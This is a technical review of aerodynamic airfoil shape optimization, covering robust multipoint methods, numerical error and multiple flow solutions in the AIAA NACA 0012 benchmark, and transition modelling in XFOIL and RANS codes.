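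They used an Euler flow code to test the method on the NACA 0012, with 20 free variables, a lift coefficient of 0.4 and Mach numbers from 0.7 to 0.8. For comparison, they optimized the same airfoil with fixed weights and with the expected-drag method, which used randomly shifted Mach numbers. Each method sampled four Mach numbers per step, and they then calculated the drag at 24 Mach numbers.

| Method | Smallest reduction at any Mach number | Largest reduction | Reduction in total drag over the 24 Mach numbers |
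|---|---|---|---|
| Profile optimization | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Multipoint, fixed weights | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Expected drag, shifted Mach numbers | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |

The fixed-weight airfoil was visibly point-tuned, with troughs in its drag curve at the four sampled Mach numbers. The other two methods avoided this. The profile method also produced nearly the same airfoil whether it was run with three, four or eight Mach numbers.

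But the profile method's airfoil had the most drag of the three. The point-tuned airfoil's drag curve lay below the profile method's over the range. The profile method left 30.3% of the original total drag and the fixed-weight method 18.9%, so the smoother design had about 60% more drag. A point-tuned airfoil isn't necessarily worse than one with a smooth drag curve, although Drela's one-point airfoils show that it can be worse than the starting shape.

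Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the rule that each step must improve every sampled condition. The method can reach a shape that no small step improves at every condition, even though a better airfoil exists further away. They designed it to make cautious changes so that an engineer could stop at any point with a usable improvement. At a lift coefficient of 0.2, where the NACA 0012 was already almost optimal at the lower Mach numbers, the method allowed a small increase in drag near Mach 0.73 and moved the start of the drag rise to a higher speed.

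The percentages would be smaller for a real airfoil, which also has friction drag.

### How much the shifted Mach numbers matter

Padula and Li, in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, then compared the options in one program. They again started from the NACA 0012, with 20 variables and the same Mach range. Their 12 cases varied the step size, whether drag had to fall at every sampled Mach number, and whether those Mach numbers were fixed or shifted by up to 0.04 each time.

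All 12 cases reduced the drag over the whole range and gave smooth airfoils. In one of them, the drag at Mach 0.8 fell from 200 counts after 10 steps to 80 after 40. Shifting the Mach numbers made very little difference. Padula and Li concluded that choosing the direction and controlling the step size were the key to success, and that the other options mainly affected how quickly the search progressed and which airfoil it reached.

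A run with four fixed Mach numbers gave almost the same drag curve after 50 steps as a run with 21, the number of conditions that 20 variables need under the rule. With one evaluation per Mach number per step, the smaller run needed 200 evaluations and the larger one 1,050. The four-point run did not require the drag to fall at every Mach number, but it took small steps that changed the shape as little as possible.

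This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a finished optimum. In the earlier tests by Li and colleagues, the fixed-weight airfoil had no troughs after 25 steps and developed them only near the end of the run. Small steps may prevent tuning partly because the search stops before it reaches the tuned optimum. If so, running the program longer to save a few more drag counts could bring the troughs back.

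Padula and colleagues also returned to RAE 2822, this time using a RANS code, 35 control points for the shape, and Drela's lift coefficient and four Mach numbers. They aimed to cut drag by 3% per step. They did not allow the maximum thickness to decrease, controlled the thickness at two spars, and moved five control points near the trailing edge as a group. These constraints addressed some of the gaps Drela had found.

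After ten steps, drag was lower at the four sampled Mach numbers and at those between them. It would have fallen by 26% if every step had met its target. The actual reduction was largest at the highest Mach number and smaller below Mach 0.73, the RAE 2822's original design speed. This is reasonable, since the original designers had left less to gain there.

Padula and colleagues found one weakness that better sampling would not fix. Errors in the gradients could produce a random bump on the surface that the optimizer could not then remove, and later steps tended to make the surface wavier. They recommended adding a smoothing procedure, as Drela had, even though the method was supposed to make smoothing unnecessary.

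Li and Padula (2003) report in *Robust Airfoil Optimization in High Resolution Design Space* that they tried the method on several advanced airfoils made by experienced designers, and that it produced airfoils as good as or better than any from traditional methods. This is a harder test than starting from the NACA 0012, which was a poor airfoil for these speeds and easy to improve.

### Errors that occur at every Mach number

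Robust optimization deals with the conditions in which an airfoil flies. If the code's error at Mach number M is e(x, M), the optimizer minimizes

J_code(x) = ∫ D_true(x, M) p(M) dM + ∫ e(x, M) p(M) dM

Averaging over Mach numbers partly cancels an error that is positive at some Mach numbers and negative at others, but not one that has the same sign at all of them.

Suppose the earlier example includes a fifth airfoil, E, whose true drag is 120 counts at all five Mach numbers, but the code leaves out some of the physics and predicts 105. E then has the lowest predicted expected drag, worst case and mean plus variance, so optimizing any of the three robust objectives gives E. Its true expected drag is higher than any other airfoil's in the table, including the point-tuned A's. Optimizing the two-point objective still gives A, which is the better airfoil in this case.

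The NASA tests with the Euler code were open to this kind of error, because the code left out the boundary layer at every Mach number. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their airfoils might therefore be somewhat unrealistic. They also quoted Elliott and Peraire's warning that almost any attempt to minimize the cruise drag of a modern supercritical wing with the Euler equations is "doomed to failure". Elliott and Peraire still considered such calculations useful as a first step.

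The RANS calculations for RAE 2822 include friction, but they depend on a turbulence model, which is a separate source of uncertainty. Drela used MSES and could compare its results for the original RAE 2822 with measured pressures. As with the C-141, agreement on the original airfoil gives only limited support to the drag predicted for a shape with bumps where its shocks used to be.

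## The NACA 0012 benchmark: seven optimized airfoils checked on finer grids

Numerical error has played only a small part in the cases so far. In 2013 a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) set up a discussion group with four test problems for optimizers, one of which isolates numerical error. The goal is to minimize drag according to the Euler equations rather than in real air, so ignoring friction doesn't count as an error, and only the accuracy with which each team solved those equations is in question.

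*An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (Destarac, Carrier and colleagues, 2018) describes how the French aerospace laboratory ONERA recomputed the drag of seven airfoils from six teams with a single Euler code. Destarac and colleagues had expected the work to be "straightforward and dull".

### Blunt noses and flat tops

The starting shape is the NACA 0012, modified slightly to have a sharp trailing edge. It flies at Mach 0.85 and zero angle of attack, so a symmetrical airfoil should produce no lift. The optimizer minimizes pressure drag while keeping the airfoil at least as thick as the original everywhere along the chord. The NACA 0012 has about 471 counts of drag, almost all of it wave drag.

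All seven optimized airfoils have a blunt nose, a flat top, a strongly curved rear and a wide angle at the trailing edge. Yang, Da Ronch and colleagues (2018) ran the same problem and explain in *Sensitivity Assessment of Optimal Solution in Aerodynamic Design Optimisation using SU2* how such a nose helps. The air speeds up sharply around it, producing a peak of suction, and then slows again, which weakens the shock further back. In their calculation, the shock also moved from about 75% of the chord to about 90%.

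A real boundary layer might separate behind a suction peak like this. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Benchmarks with Error Control and Automatic Parameterization*, by Anderson, Nemec and Aftosmis, describes the design of airfoil 6 in the table below. Its nose became blunter each time they gave the optimizer more variables. They considered this the expected answer to the problem, but thought the airfoil would perform poorly in viscous flow and at other flight conditions.

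ONERA used three grids, with 256, 512 and 1,024 cells in each direction. The table gives the drag in counts.

| Airfoil | Team | Final number of shape variables | Coarse grid | Medium grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACA 0012 | | | 473.3 | 471.6 | 471.2 |
| 1 | ONERA | 127 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| 2 | McGill University | 16 | 69.0 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| 3 | University of Toronto | 18 | 54.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
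| 4 | University of Bristol | 15 | 106.3 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 | Boeing | 799 | 99.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| 6 | NASA and Stanford University | 31 | 84.9 | 55.1 | 44.7 |
| 7 | ONERA, starting from airfoil 1 | 96 | 52.3 | 32.5 | 27.9 |

More design variables did not guarantee a better result. Boeing's team used 799 variables and by far the finest optimization grid, but its airfoil has more than twice the drag of the one from McGill's team, which used 16 variables. The teams also used different optimizers and flow codes, so the table doesn't show the effect of any one choice.

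### Spurious drag

The NACA 0012's drag changes by only 2.1 counts, or about half a percent, between the coarse and fine grids, but the coarse grid nearly doubles the computed drag of airfoil 6. An engineer who tested the grids on the NACA 0012 alone would therefore overestimate the coarse grid's accuracy for airfoil 6.

The extra drag comes mostly from the nose. Air slows to a stop at the front of the nose, where high pressure pushes the airfoil backwards, then speeds up around the shoulders, where suction pulls it forwards. In an exact frictionless flow without shocks, the backward and forward pressure forces over the whole surface cancel. A coarse grid has too few cells to follow the abrupt changes around a blunt nose. Codes like ONERA's also add artificial dissipation, a smoothing term that keeps the calculation stable and acts most strongly where the flow changes quickly from cell to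 cell. Like friction, it lowers the stagnation pressure of the air, so the forces no longer cancel. Engineers call the remainder spurious drag because it appears in the code's output but not in the exact solution of the equations.

Destarac and colleagues compared the noses of airfoils 3 and 6. Airfoil 6 is much blunter, and its computed drag falls by 40.2 counts from the coarse grid to the fine one, compared with 11.6 for airfoil 3. A perfectly square nose would create infinite pressure gradients in a frictionless flow, so the best shapes for this problem are among the hardest to compute.

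This error raises the predicted drag of every airfoil in the table, but by different amounts, so it distorts the ranking. On the coarse grid, airfoil 3 has 15.0 counts less drag than airfoil 2, but on the fine grid it has 10.6 counts more. The coarse grid therefore overestimates airfoil 2's drag by 25.6 counts more than airfoil 3's. In the earlier formula, the error e(x) is positive everywhere but larger for blunter noses. An optimizer using such a grid might stop at a nose less blunt than the one that minimizes drag under the Euler equations.

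Yang and colleagues used a grid about a quarter as dense as ONERA's coarse one, after judging it adequate in a preliminary grid study. On this grid, the NACA 0012 had 468.0 counts of drag, close to ONERA's value, and their best optimized airfoil had 80.5. Some of the gap between this and ONERA's 27.9 may be spurious drag, but the result also depended heavily on how they described the shape. With 30 variables, changing only the width of the bumps the optimizer could add to the surface shifted the final drag by more than 100 counts. They concluded that nobody can know in advance how sensitive an optimized design will be to such settings.

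### Two drag values for one airfoil

The drag values in the table come from ONERA's second attempt. In the first, the engineers ran each airfoil at Mach 0.85 on all three grids. The drag of airfoil 2 rose to about 90 counts on the finer grids, although its designers at McGill had checked it with several codes and consistently found about 40. Grid refinement is the usual test for numerical error, so the rise seemed to show that airfoil 2 was a product of inaccurate calculation.

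Each side of the airfoil had one supersonic region on the coarse grid but two on the finer grids. Each of the two ended in a shock, with slower air between them. The double shock causes much more wave drag.

ONERA then changed the Mach number in steps of 0.0001, starting each calculation from the previous flow. On the fine grid, airfoils 2 and 7 kept the single region as the Mach number fell below 0.85, then jumped to the high-drag flow with two regions. When the Mach number rose again, they kept the two regions until it had passed 0.85. Because of this dependence on the previous flow, called hysteresis, the same code on the same grid could give either flow for the same airfoil at exactly Mach 0.85.

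As the Mach number fell, airfoil 7 jumped from the low-drag flow at 0.849425 to the high-drag flow at 0.849424, which is only about 0.17 metres per second below the design speed at an airliner's cruising altitude. Between these two Mach numbers, the code found a lopsided flow with one supersonic region above the airfoil and two below.

Destarac and colleagues cite Kuz'min and Ivanova's explanation for why the change is sudden. In a steady flow with shocks, the downstream edge of one supersonic region cannot touch the upstream edge of another, so when a single region splits, a gap of some size must appear at once.

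For the final comparison, ONERA lowered the Mach number for each airfoil from 0.8505 to 0.85025 and then to the design value of 0.85. This gave the low-drag flow for every airfoil that seemed to have two possible flows.

Destarac and colleagues conclude that six of the seven airfoils have two solutions. They showed this directly only for airfoils 2 and 7, and inferred it for airfoils 1, 3, 4 and 6 from sudden jumps on the coarse grid as the Mach number fell. Airfoil 5 changed smoothly, because its second region grew from nothing without touching the first. Since airfoil 5 also had one of the highest drags, they suggest that an airfoil with very low drag at one transonic condition may be unstable at nearby conditions. The evidence for this trade-off is weak, because airfoil 4 had slightly more drag than airfoil 5 and still jumped.

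With two solutions, the drag no longer depends on the shape alone. This did no visible harm here because every team's optimizer had settled on the low-drag flow. But if a search moved to the other flow partway through, a tiny change of shape could raise the computed drag by more than 50 counts, and a gradient calculated beforehand would not predict the rise.

Many calculations would also miss the asymmetric flow. Anderson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues computed the flow over only the upper half of the airfoil and assumed that the flow over the lower half mirrored it. *Stability of Inviscid Flow over Airfoils Admitting Multiple Numerical Solutions* describes both symmetric and asymmetric flows over a symmetrical airfoil at zero angle of attack. An asymmetric flow generally produces lift, which a half-airfoil calculation rules out.

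### Earlier double solutions, and what friction does to them

ONERA's engineers knew what to look for because of Jameson's 1991 paper, *Airfoils Admitting Non-Unique Solutions to the Euler Equations*. Kuzmin's *Sensitivity Analysis of Transonic Flow over J-78 Wings* (2015) reports that Jameson designed four airfoils that have two solutions within narrow ranges of Mach number and angle of attack. Richter and Leyland later confirmed this for one of them, the J-78, with a different kind of grid. In 2012, Jameson, Vassberg and Ou found more examples, including airfoils of the same type as the benchmark's optimized shapes. Destarac and colleagues note that Jameson had already warned in the 1991 paper that optimization does not necessarily lead to a good design.

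Chuen and Hafez (2021), in *Numerical simulations of transonic flows with non-unique solutions*, found the effect both with simple numerical schemes of their own and with OVERFLOW, an established NASA code, so it does not depend on one program. But all these results come from equations solved on a grid, so they don't prove that the exact Euler equations have two solutions.

Destarac and colleagues did not compute any of the seven airfoils with friction, so the evidence about viscous flow comes from related shapes. They report that Ou, Jameson and Vassberg confirmed multiple solutions in unsteady viscous calculations for airfoils from the 2012 paper. Kuzmin used unsteady RANS to study wings with the J-78 section. On a straight wing, the two supersonic regions on the upper surface merged between Mach 0.8635 and 0.8640. The rear shocks also oscillated without any outside disturbance, which made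 the lift fluctuate. On a slightly swept wing, the upper-surface pressures changed markedly when the flight speed changed by less than 1 metre per second. Kuzmin suggests that an aircraft could meet such conditions in a vertical gust.

*Multiple Solutions of Transonic Flow over NACA0012 Airfoil* reports wind-tunnel tests and unsteady RANS calculations for the original NACA 0012. Both showed buffet, an oscillation of the shock and the flow around it, in a narrow range of Mach numbers where potential-flow codes predict two solutions. The Euler equations had given only one solution for this airfoil at those conditions, but they gave several when the researchers thickened the airfoil by the boundary layer's displacement thickness.

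Friction therefore does not reliably remove the problem. In this case it made several solutions possible, and the real flow oscillated. It is unknown whether the seven optimized airfoils would behave this way. Their blunt noses and steep tails might make the flow separate first.

### A shock that vanished on a coarse grid

In the ONERA comparison, numerical dissipation added drag. It can also smear out a shock, which makes a shape look better than it is. *Monolithic p-Adaptive High-Order Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (Coppeans, Fidkowski and Martins, 2025) documents this on the AIAA group's second test problem. The goal is to minimize the viscous drag of the RAE 2822 airfoil at Mach 0.734 and a lift coefficient of 0.824, with limits on pitching moment and area.

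Their RANS code represents the flow inside each cell by a polynomial. A higher degree gives a more accurate solution on the same grid but takes more computation. They optimized the airfoil with degrees 1, 2 and 3, and once with a method that raised the degree only where needed. Then they recomputed each result on a finer grid with degree 3.

| Polynomial degree during optimization | Predicted drag, counts | Recomputed drag, counts | Computing time, hours |
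|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147.5 | 111.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 106.7 | 105.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 104.3 | 104.1 | 39.9 |
| Varying from 1 to 3 | 104.6 | 104.1 | 20.8 |

With degree 1, the optimized airfoil appeared to have no shock, but the more accurate calculation showed two weak shocks on its upper surface. Coppeans and colleagues conclude that the optimizer had reduced the wave drag through numerical error instead of changes in shape. They found the same pattern with a more conventional code, where shocks reappeared when airfoils optimized on coarser grids were analyzed on the finest one.

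The dissipation made the wave drag look too low, but it also added so much drag of its own that the predicted total was 36 counts too high. None of these studies documents an optimized airfoil whose total drag looked too low because of numerical dissipation. In this case, the dissipation led the optimizer to a poorer shape, with about 7.5 counts more drag than the degree-3 airfoil. An engineer who checked only whether the recomputed drag was higher than the prediction would have missed the problem.

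A large grid error does not always do this much harm. Coppeans and colleagues also optimized an airfoil at Mach 0.5, where shocks were not a concern. The coarsest grid overestimated its drag by about 15 counts, yet the airfoil optimized on that grid had only about 1 count more drag than the best one. Here, quite different shapes have almost the same drag, so choosing the wrong one adds little.

### False minima

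A coarse grid can also create a minimum where the equations have none. Take the earlier one-variable example, with a true drag of 100 + 50x² counts, and let the code's error be a small ripple:

J_code(x) = 100 + 50x² + 0.5 cos(100x)

The ripple changes the drag by at most half a count, but its slope reaches 50 counts per unit of x. The slope of the true drag is 100x, so the two slopes can cancel and create false minima where x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The outermost false minima are about 0.46 from the center, where the true drag is 110.6 counts. A gradient-based search that starts further out can stop there, more than 10 counts above the best airfoil. XFOIL's drag predictions contain similar small dips because of the way it divides the surface into panels.

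In *Insensitive functionals, inconsistent gradients, spurious minima, and regularized functionals* (2002), Burkardt, Gunzburger and Peterson studied slow viscous flow through a channel with a bump on its lower wall. One variable set the rate of flow and three set the shape of the bump. They computed the flow for a chosen smooth bump, then used an optimizer to try to recover that bump by matching the velocities just behind it. They knew which variable values would give the best possible score, which was zero.

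The optimizer started from a flat wall and converged after 44 steps. The score and its gradient were almost zero, but the bump's three variables were 0.14, 0.54 and 0.06 instead of the correct 0.375, 0.5 and 0.375. The grid was fine enough to compute this flow accurately.

As the grid was refined, the first bump variable went from 0.14 to −1.46 and then to −1.91, and the bump became wavier. A genuine minimum should settle down with refinement, so Burkardt and colleagues concluded that the discretization had created this one. They described this test as good but not foolproof. They thought a fine enough grid would push the false minimum so far away that an ordinary starting guess would lead to the true one, but that such a grid would take too much computation to be practical.

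Their remedy was to add a penalty for steep slopes on the bump:

J_penalized = J + (ε/2) ∫ (dy/dx)² dx

The height of the bump is y, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. A large ε flattens the bump, while a very small one leaves the false minimum in place. With ε near 0.0001, the optimizer came close to the right shape. Burkardt and colleagues then removed the penalty and restarted from that shape, which gave 0.3735, 0.5001 and 0.3747. This two-stage method could help in airfoil design too, but choosing ε would be harder because an airfoil designer doesn't have the correct answer, which Burkardt and colleagues could compare with each result.

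They also found that the gradient can be inconsistent with the computed score. Differentiating the flow equations before putting them on a grid does not give the exact gradient of that score. At some shapes, the direction it gave made the score worse, and one search stopped after 33 steps because no step in that direction improved the score. Differentiating the equations after they are on the grid avoids this problem but does not remove false minima. The optimizer in the 44-step run had a consistent gradient.

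### Measuring and controlling the error

The simplest safeguard is to recompute the optimized airfoil, as well as the starting one, on finer grids. If the code is second-order accurate, halving the cell size divides the error by four, so the error left on the finest grid is about a third of the change in drag from the previous grid. For airfoil 6, that change was 10.4 counts, which puts the exact drag near 41.2 counts. In ONERA's table, the drag of this airfoil converges more slowly than second order, and allowing for that gives about 39 counts. Anderson and colleagues had obtained 41.3 counts with a different code and kind of grid. Destarac and colleagues did not publish extrapolated values, because the coarse grid was too coarse and some airfoils did not converge regularly enough.

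Airfoil 2 shows that the engineer needs to compare drag values and also check that the flow has the same pattern of shocks on every grid.

Engineers can also separate spurious drag from physical drag on a single grid. In an exact frictionless flow, entropy rises only across shocks, so entropy that appears elsewhere, such as around the nose, must come from numerical error. The drag is roughly proportional to the extra entropy the air carries away, so adding up the entropy produced at the shocks gives the wave drag, and the rest is spurious. Destarac described this kind of analysis in lectures in 2003. If an optimizer minimized only the wave drag, spurious drag would no longer steer it away from blunt noses, but the optimizer could still gain from a smeared shock like the one on the RAE 2822.

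Adjoint equations, which supply the gradient, can also estimate the grid error. The program inserts the coarse solution into the equations for a finer grid. The solution does not satisfy them exactly and leaves a residual R in each cell. The adjoint solution Ψ gives the effect of a residual in each cell on the drag, so

coarse-grid drag − fine-grid drag ≈ −ΣΨR

with the sum over all cells. The program then refines the cells that contribute most. These are not always the cells with the largest residuals. In supersonic flow, for instance, even large residuals downstream of an airfoil have no effect on the forces on its surface.

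Nemec and Aftosmis (2013) set out to control this error during optimization, without grids made by hand. Anderson and colleagues applied the approach to the benchmark and adapted the grid to every new shape. The airfoil's drag fell from 471.3 counts to 41.3, with an estimated final error of about 0.3. To keep the error small, the program had to refine the grid from 26,000 to 61,000 cells, because the optimizer had moved towards shapes that were harder to compute. A grid chosen for the NACA 0012 would have become steadily less accurate.

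Using a fine grid from the first step wastes computation. Anderson and colleagues showed that coarse grids are good enough for most of the early improvement. But optimizing too far on a coarse grid can lead to a false optimum. Coppeans and colleagues report that when Nemec and Aftosmis did this, the optimizer needed extra steps on the finer grids to move away from it.

Later methods differ mainly in which error they control. According to Coppeans and colleagues, Hicken and Alonso estimated the error in the gradient, because a search stops where the gradient is zero. The method reached a better result than a fixed grid did, but it could not handle constraints such as a required lift. *Variable-fidelity Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with Output-based Adapted Meshes* (Chen and Fidkowski, 2020) included errors in the constraints. These errors matter because an airfoil with less lift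 than the code predicts has to fly at a larger angle of attack, which changes its drag.

Coppeans and colleagues combined the two errors into one number by adding the error in drag to the error in each constraint, weighted by how much that constraint affects drag. They let the engineer set a target for this number, in this case half a count, and refined the solution as the search approached the optimum. On the RAE 2822, this took about half as long as using degree 3 everywhere and gave the same drag. A conventional code on a fixed grid with as many unknowns as the degree-3 run was much faster than theirs, and its airfoil had only about 0.6 counts more drag, which would be a reasonable compromise for many projects.

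An error estimate applies only to the solution the code has found. Near their final design, Anderson and colleagues sometimes obtained a second solution, with stronger shocks and about twice the drag, when the grid was too coarse or its outer boundary was too close. For the NACA 0012, a boundary 24 chord lengths away was enough to get within 2 counts, but the optimized airfoil needed about 96. An estimated error of 0.3 counts did not reveal another solution with drag some 40 counts higher.

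## Two codes judge each other's airfoils

Refining the grid can reveal numerical error but not missing physics. To look for missing physics, an engineer can optimize the same airfoil with two codes that leave out different effects, then analyze each result with the other code. Adler and colleagues did this in 2022 with XFOIL, which predicts transition but not shocks, and ADflow, a RANS code that captures shocks. Their ADflow analysis omitted transition because they ran the code fully turbulent.

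### One problem, two sweeps

Each of the more than 500 optimizations minimized drag at one flight condition and a fixed lift coefficient. The limits on area, nose radius and thickness described earlier applied, along with a condition that tied the upper and lower surfaces together at the nose to keep the curve there smooth.

Adler and colleagues accepted the risk of point-tuning because sampling several conditions would have made it harder to tell which code suits which condition.

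| | Mach sweep | Reynolds sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Mach 0.1 to 0.8 | Reynolds number 400,000 to 100 million |
| Held fixed | Reynolds number 10 million, lift coefficient 0.5 | Mach 0.3, lift coefficient 0.5 |
| Codes used to optimize | XFOIL, ADflow | XFOIL, XFOIL run fully turbulent, ADflow |
| Codes used to compare drag | Both | XFOIL with transition |
| Main result | XFOIL's airfoils develop strong shocks above Mach 0.65 | XFOIL's airfoils have 20 to 25 counts less drag |

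In the Mach sweep, optimizing with XFOIL produced similar airfoils at different speeds, because XFOIL does not model shocks and the optimizer therefore did not shape the airfoils to avoid them. When ADflow analyzed these airfoils, it showed strong shocks above Mach 0.65, and their drag rose increasingly above that of the airfoils optimized with ADflow. At Mach 0.8, the XFOIL-optimized airfoil had more than four times the drag of the ADflow-optimized one, which still had no shocks. Adler and colleagues concluded that XFOIL's simple compressibility correction is good enough for optimization up to Mach 0.65.

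They gave another reason not to use XFOIL at higher speeds. Wings for those speeds are usually swept, and on a swept wing air also drifts sideways within the boundary layer. This crossflow can make the layer turbulent, but XFOIL tracks only the waves that travel with the main flow. XFOIL's airfoils tend to have a strong fall in pressure, which suppresses those waves but makes transition by crossflow more likely.

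### Why XFOIL's airfoils had to win in XFOIL

The Reynolds sweep appears to show that modeling transition saves 20 to 25 counts at every Reynolds number from 400,000 to 100 million. But XFOIL calculated all the drags in that comparison. Let D(x) be the drag that XFOIL predicts for airfoil x, let X be the airfoil optimized with XFOIL, and let A be the one optimized with ADflow. Both meet the same constraints, so if the optimizer has done its job,

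D(X) ≤ D(A)

This is true no matter how inaccurate XFOIL is. It was even more certain here because Adler and colleagues normally started XFOIL's optimizer from the finished ADflow airfoil, so any progress from there lowered the drag that XFOIL predicted.

The size of the gap does carry some information. With e(x) for XFOIL's error, as before, the predicted gap is

D(A) − D(X) = true gap + [e(A) − e(X)]

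The optimizer favors shapes with low e, so e(X) will tend to be lower than e(A). The 20 to 25 counts therefore probably overstate the true saving.

The Mach sweep has the same flaw in the other direction, since ADflow was bound to predict less drag for the airfoils optimized with it. The result is still convincing, because shocks are a real effect that XFOIL cannot represent, and a fourfold difference is too large to put down to ordinary errors in ADflow. Transition is also real, but the saving in the Reynolds sweep depends on how accurately XFOIL predicts the transition point on shapes that the optimizer chose because XFOIL predicted it would be far back.

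When XFOIL was run fully turbulent, so that neither code included laminar flow, it gave airfoils much like ADflow's in both shape and drag at most Reynolds numbers. The gap must therefore come mainly from transition.

### The very thick airfoils

The gap stayed open up to a Reynolds number of 100 million, although Adler and colleagues had expected it to close at some high Reynolds number. On a given airfoil, transition moves towards the nose as the Reynolds number rises, so XFOIL's boundary layer should eventually be almost as turbulent as ADflow's. The gap remained because the optimizer kept changing the shape to delay transition.

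It did this by making the airfoil thicker and moving the thickest point towards the tail. On such an airfoil, air speeds up and its pressure falls over a longer stretch of the surface, which slows the growth of the waves that cause transition. Most of XFOIL's airfoils had more than the minimum area, although a thinner airfoil would normally have less drag.

Behind the thickest point, the upper and lower surfaces have to meet within a short distance, so the pressure rises steeply. Adler and colleagues thought the flow would probably separate there and add drag that XFOIL does not capture. They therefore recommended modeling transition at Reynolds numbers up to 10 million and called the designs for higher Reynolds numbers impractical. This limit falls within the range of Reynolds numbers for airliners, where laminar flow would save the most fuel.

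This was a judgement about the shapes, since they had no tunnel test or third code to check it. It was probably right, but nothing changes abruptly at 10 million. If XFOIL underestimates separation drag on the thickest airfoils, it may also underestimate it slightly less on the moderately thick ones just below the limit. XFOIL predicts a saving of about 30% between 5 and 10 million.

### Two starting angles, two "optimal" airfoils

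XFOIL also has a numerical fault that affects optimization. Adler and colleagues started two searches from the same NACA 0012 airfoil, one at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and the other at 5. The searches were otherwise identical, with a Mach number of 0.3, a Reynolds number of 1 million and a lift coefficient of 0.5. Both converged by the usual tests, but they ended at different airfoils.

Inaccurate gradients were not to blame. The team used a version of XFOIL that accepts complex numbers, which allows a more precise calculation than finite differences:

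dD/dx ≈ Im[D(x + ih)] / h

Here i is the square root of −1, h is a tiny step, and Im takes the imaginary part. The formula does not subtract two nearly equal drags, so it avoids magnifying rounding errors. The gradient was exact, but the function was jagged, so the gradient often did not point towards lower drag overall.

To see the jaggedness, the team calculated the drag along a straight line between the two designs. The drag dipped each time the transition point crossed from one surface panel to the next. It varied by only 0.8 counts in total, from 0.00475 to 0.00483, so each dip is a fraction of a count deep. An optimizer can still stop in one, just as it can in the false minima that a coarse grid creates.

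Raising the number of panels from 140 to 284, the program's maximum, brought the dips closer together but did not remove them. A simple calculation suggests why adding panels only partly helps. A ripple of amplitude a and spacing w has a steepest slope of 2πa/w. If doubling the number of panels halves both a and w, the slope stays the same. False minima then occur as far from the true minimum as before, and there are twice as many, though each is shallower.

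The two airfoils differ so little in predicted drag that either would be an acceptable answer. The dips matter more in a study of trends, because a jump from one false minimum to another can look like an effect of Mach or Reynolds number. Adler and colleagues therefore started XFOIL's searches from ADflow's airfoils, or from a neighbouring XFOIL result when the ADflow start gave an uneven trend. This made the results more consistent but also made the drag comparison more one-sided.

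### Putting transition into a RANS code

To design a fast wing with laminar flow, an optimizer needs a flow code that predicts both shocks and transition. Rashad and Zingg (2016), in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization for Natural Laminar Flow Using a Discrete-Adjoint Approach*, connected a two-dimensional RANS code to a simplified calculation of the wave growth that leads to transition, and included both in the adjoint equations. Halila, Martins and Fidkowski (2020), in *Adjoint-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Including Transition to Turbulence Effects*, built a transition model directly into ADflow.

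Their model adds two equations to the flow solution. One calculates n, the logarithm of the wave growth, throughout the flow. The other calculates the intermittency, the probability that the flow at a given point is turbulent. When n reaches a threshold, the intermittency rises and gradually switches on the turbulence model.

The original equations contained abrupt switches and functions that picked the larger of two values, which create kinks in the computed drag. Halila and colleagues replaced these with smooth approximations, such as

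max(a, b) ≈ ln(e^(100a) + e^(100b)) / 100

The approximation's error is largest when a and b are equal, at only about 0.007. Smoothing removes the kinks in the model's formulas, but the grid can still introduce dips.

When one code models both shocks and transition, the optimizer can trade shock drag against laminar flow. On the RAE 2822 at Mach 0.729, the optimization with transition reduced drag from 108.6 counts to 78.1. It left a stronger shock than a fully turbulent optimization did, because the pressures that keep the flow laminar for longer also tend to strengthen the shock. The optimizer could not have weighed these effects using XFOIL, which would have missed the drag from that shock, or a fully turbulent code, which would have missed the benefit of the laminar flow.

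The gradient has to account for how transition moves when the shape changes. Paredes, Mysore and colleagues (2024), in *Aerodynamic Design Optimization for Natural Laminar Flow Airfoils*, measured this effect in a NASA code. For one shape variable, the full calculation gave a drag slope of 0.1875. Holding transition in place gave −0.000276, which is nearly 700 times too small and has the wrong sign, so an optimizer using it would move the surface in the wrong direction.

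Paredes and colleagues also included crossflow. Their code predicts transition where

n(waves)/9 + [n(crossflow)/7]^2.5 = 1

If the waves have reached 6 and the crossflow disturbances 4.5, the sum is almost exactly 1, so the flow turns turbulent although neither has reached its own limit. At low speed, the method cut the drag of an unswept RAE 2822 by 30% and that of a version swept by 30 degrees by 14.5%. Neither search had finished, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of sweep.

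A RANS code that predicts transition may not be an independent check on XFOIL. Halila and colleagues' equation for n leaves out crossflow and is based on the same envelope method that XFOIL and MSES use. Dini and colleagues found that method unreliable on some airfoils, as did Würz and Wagner. Paredes and colleagues avoid it by analyzing the stability of the computed boundary layer directly, which takes more work.

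Engineers are still changing these models. *Implementation and Validation of a Transitional Model in ADflow for Aerodynamic Optimization* (Zani, 2025) adds a widely used transition model to ADflow. Zani had not finished checking the model's gradients, so the demonstration optimization still used a fully turbulent model. *Low Reynolds UAV Airfoil Adjoint-Based Optimization with SA-BCM Transition Model* (Cardoso and Marta, 2025) applies a different transition model to an airfoil for small unmanned aircraft. *Mechanism-Separated Closed-Form Transition Modeling via Field Inversion and Symbolic Regression* (2026) derives a new model by inferring corrections from data, then searching for formulas that reproduce them.

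### When the air or the surface is not as assumed

Engineers call the threshold for n the critical amplification factor. Its usual value of 9 corresponds to waves that have grown about 8,100-fold. Waves that start out larger need less growth to cause turbulence, so rougher air or a rougher surface calls for a lower threshold. Halila and colleagues calculated theirs from the turbulence of the oncoming air with a formula by Mack. At low turbulence levels, it is approximately

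n(critical) = −8.43 − 2.4 ln(T/100)

where T is the turbulence in percent. Their value of 0.15% gives a threshold of about 7.2, and a threshold of 9 corresponds to about 0.07%. Each doubling of the turbulence lowers the threshold by about 1.7.

*Transition prediction and sensitivity analysis* describes flight tests of a laminar wing that gave an n threshold of 9.0, with transition predicted to within 5%. This supports the usual value for a clean wing in calm air, but the threshold also depends on how a code calculates n, and it changes once insects or ice roughen the nose.

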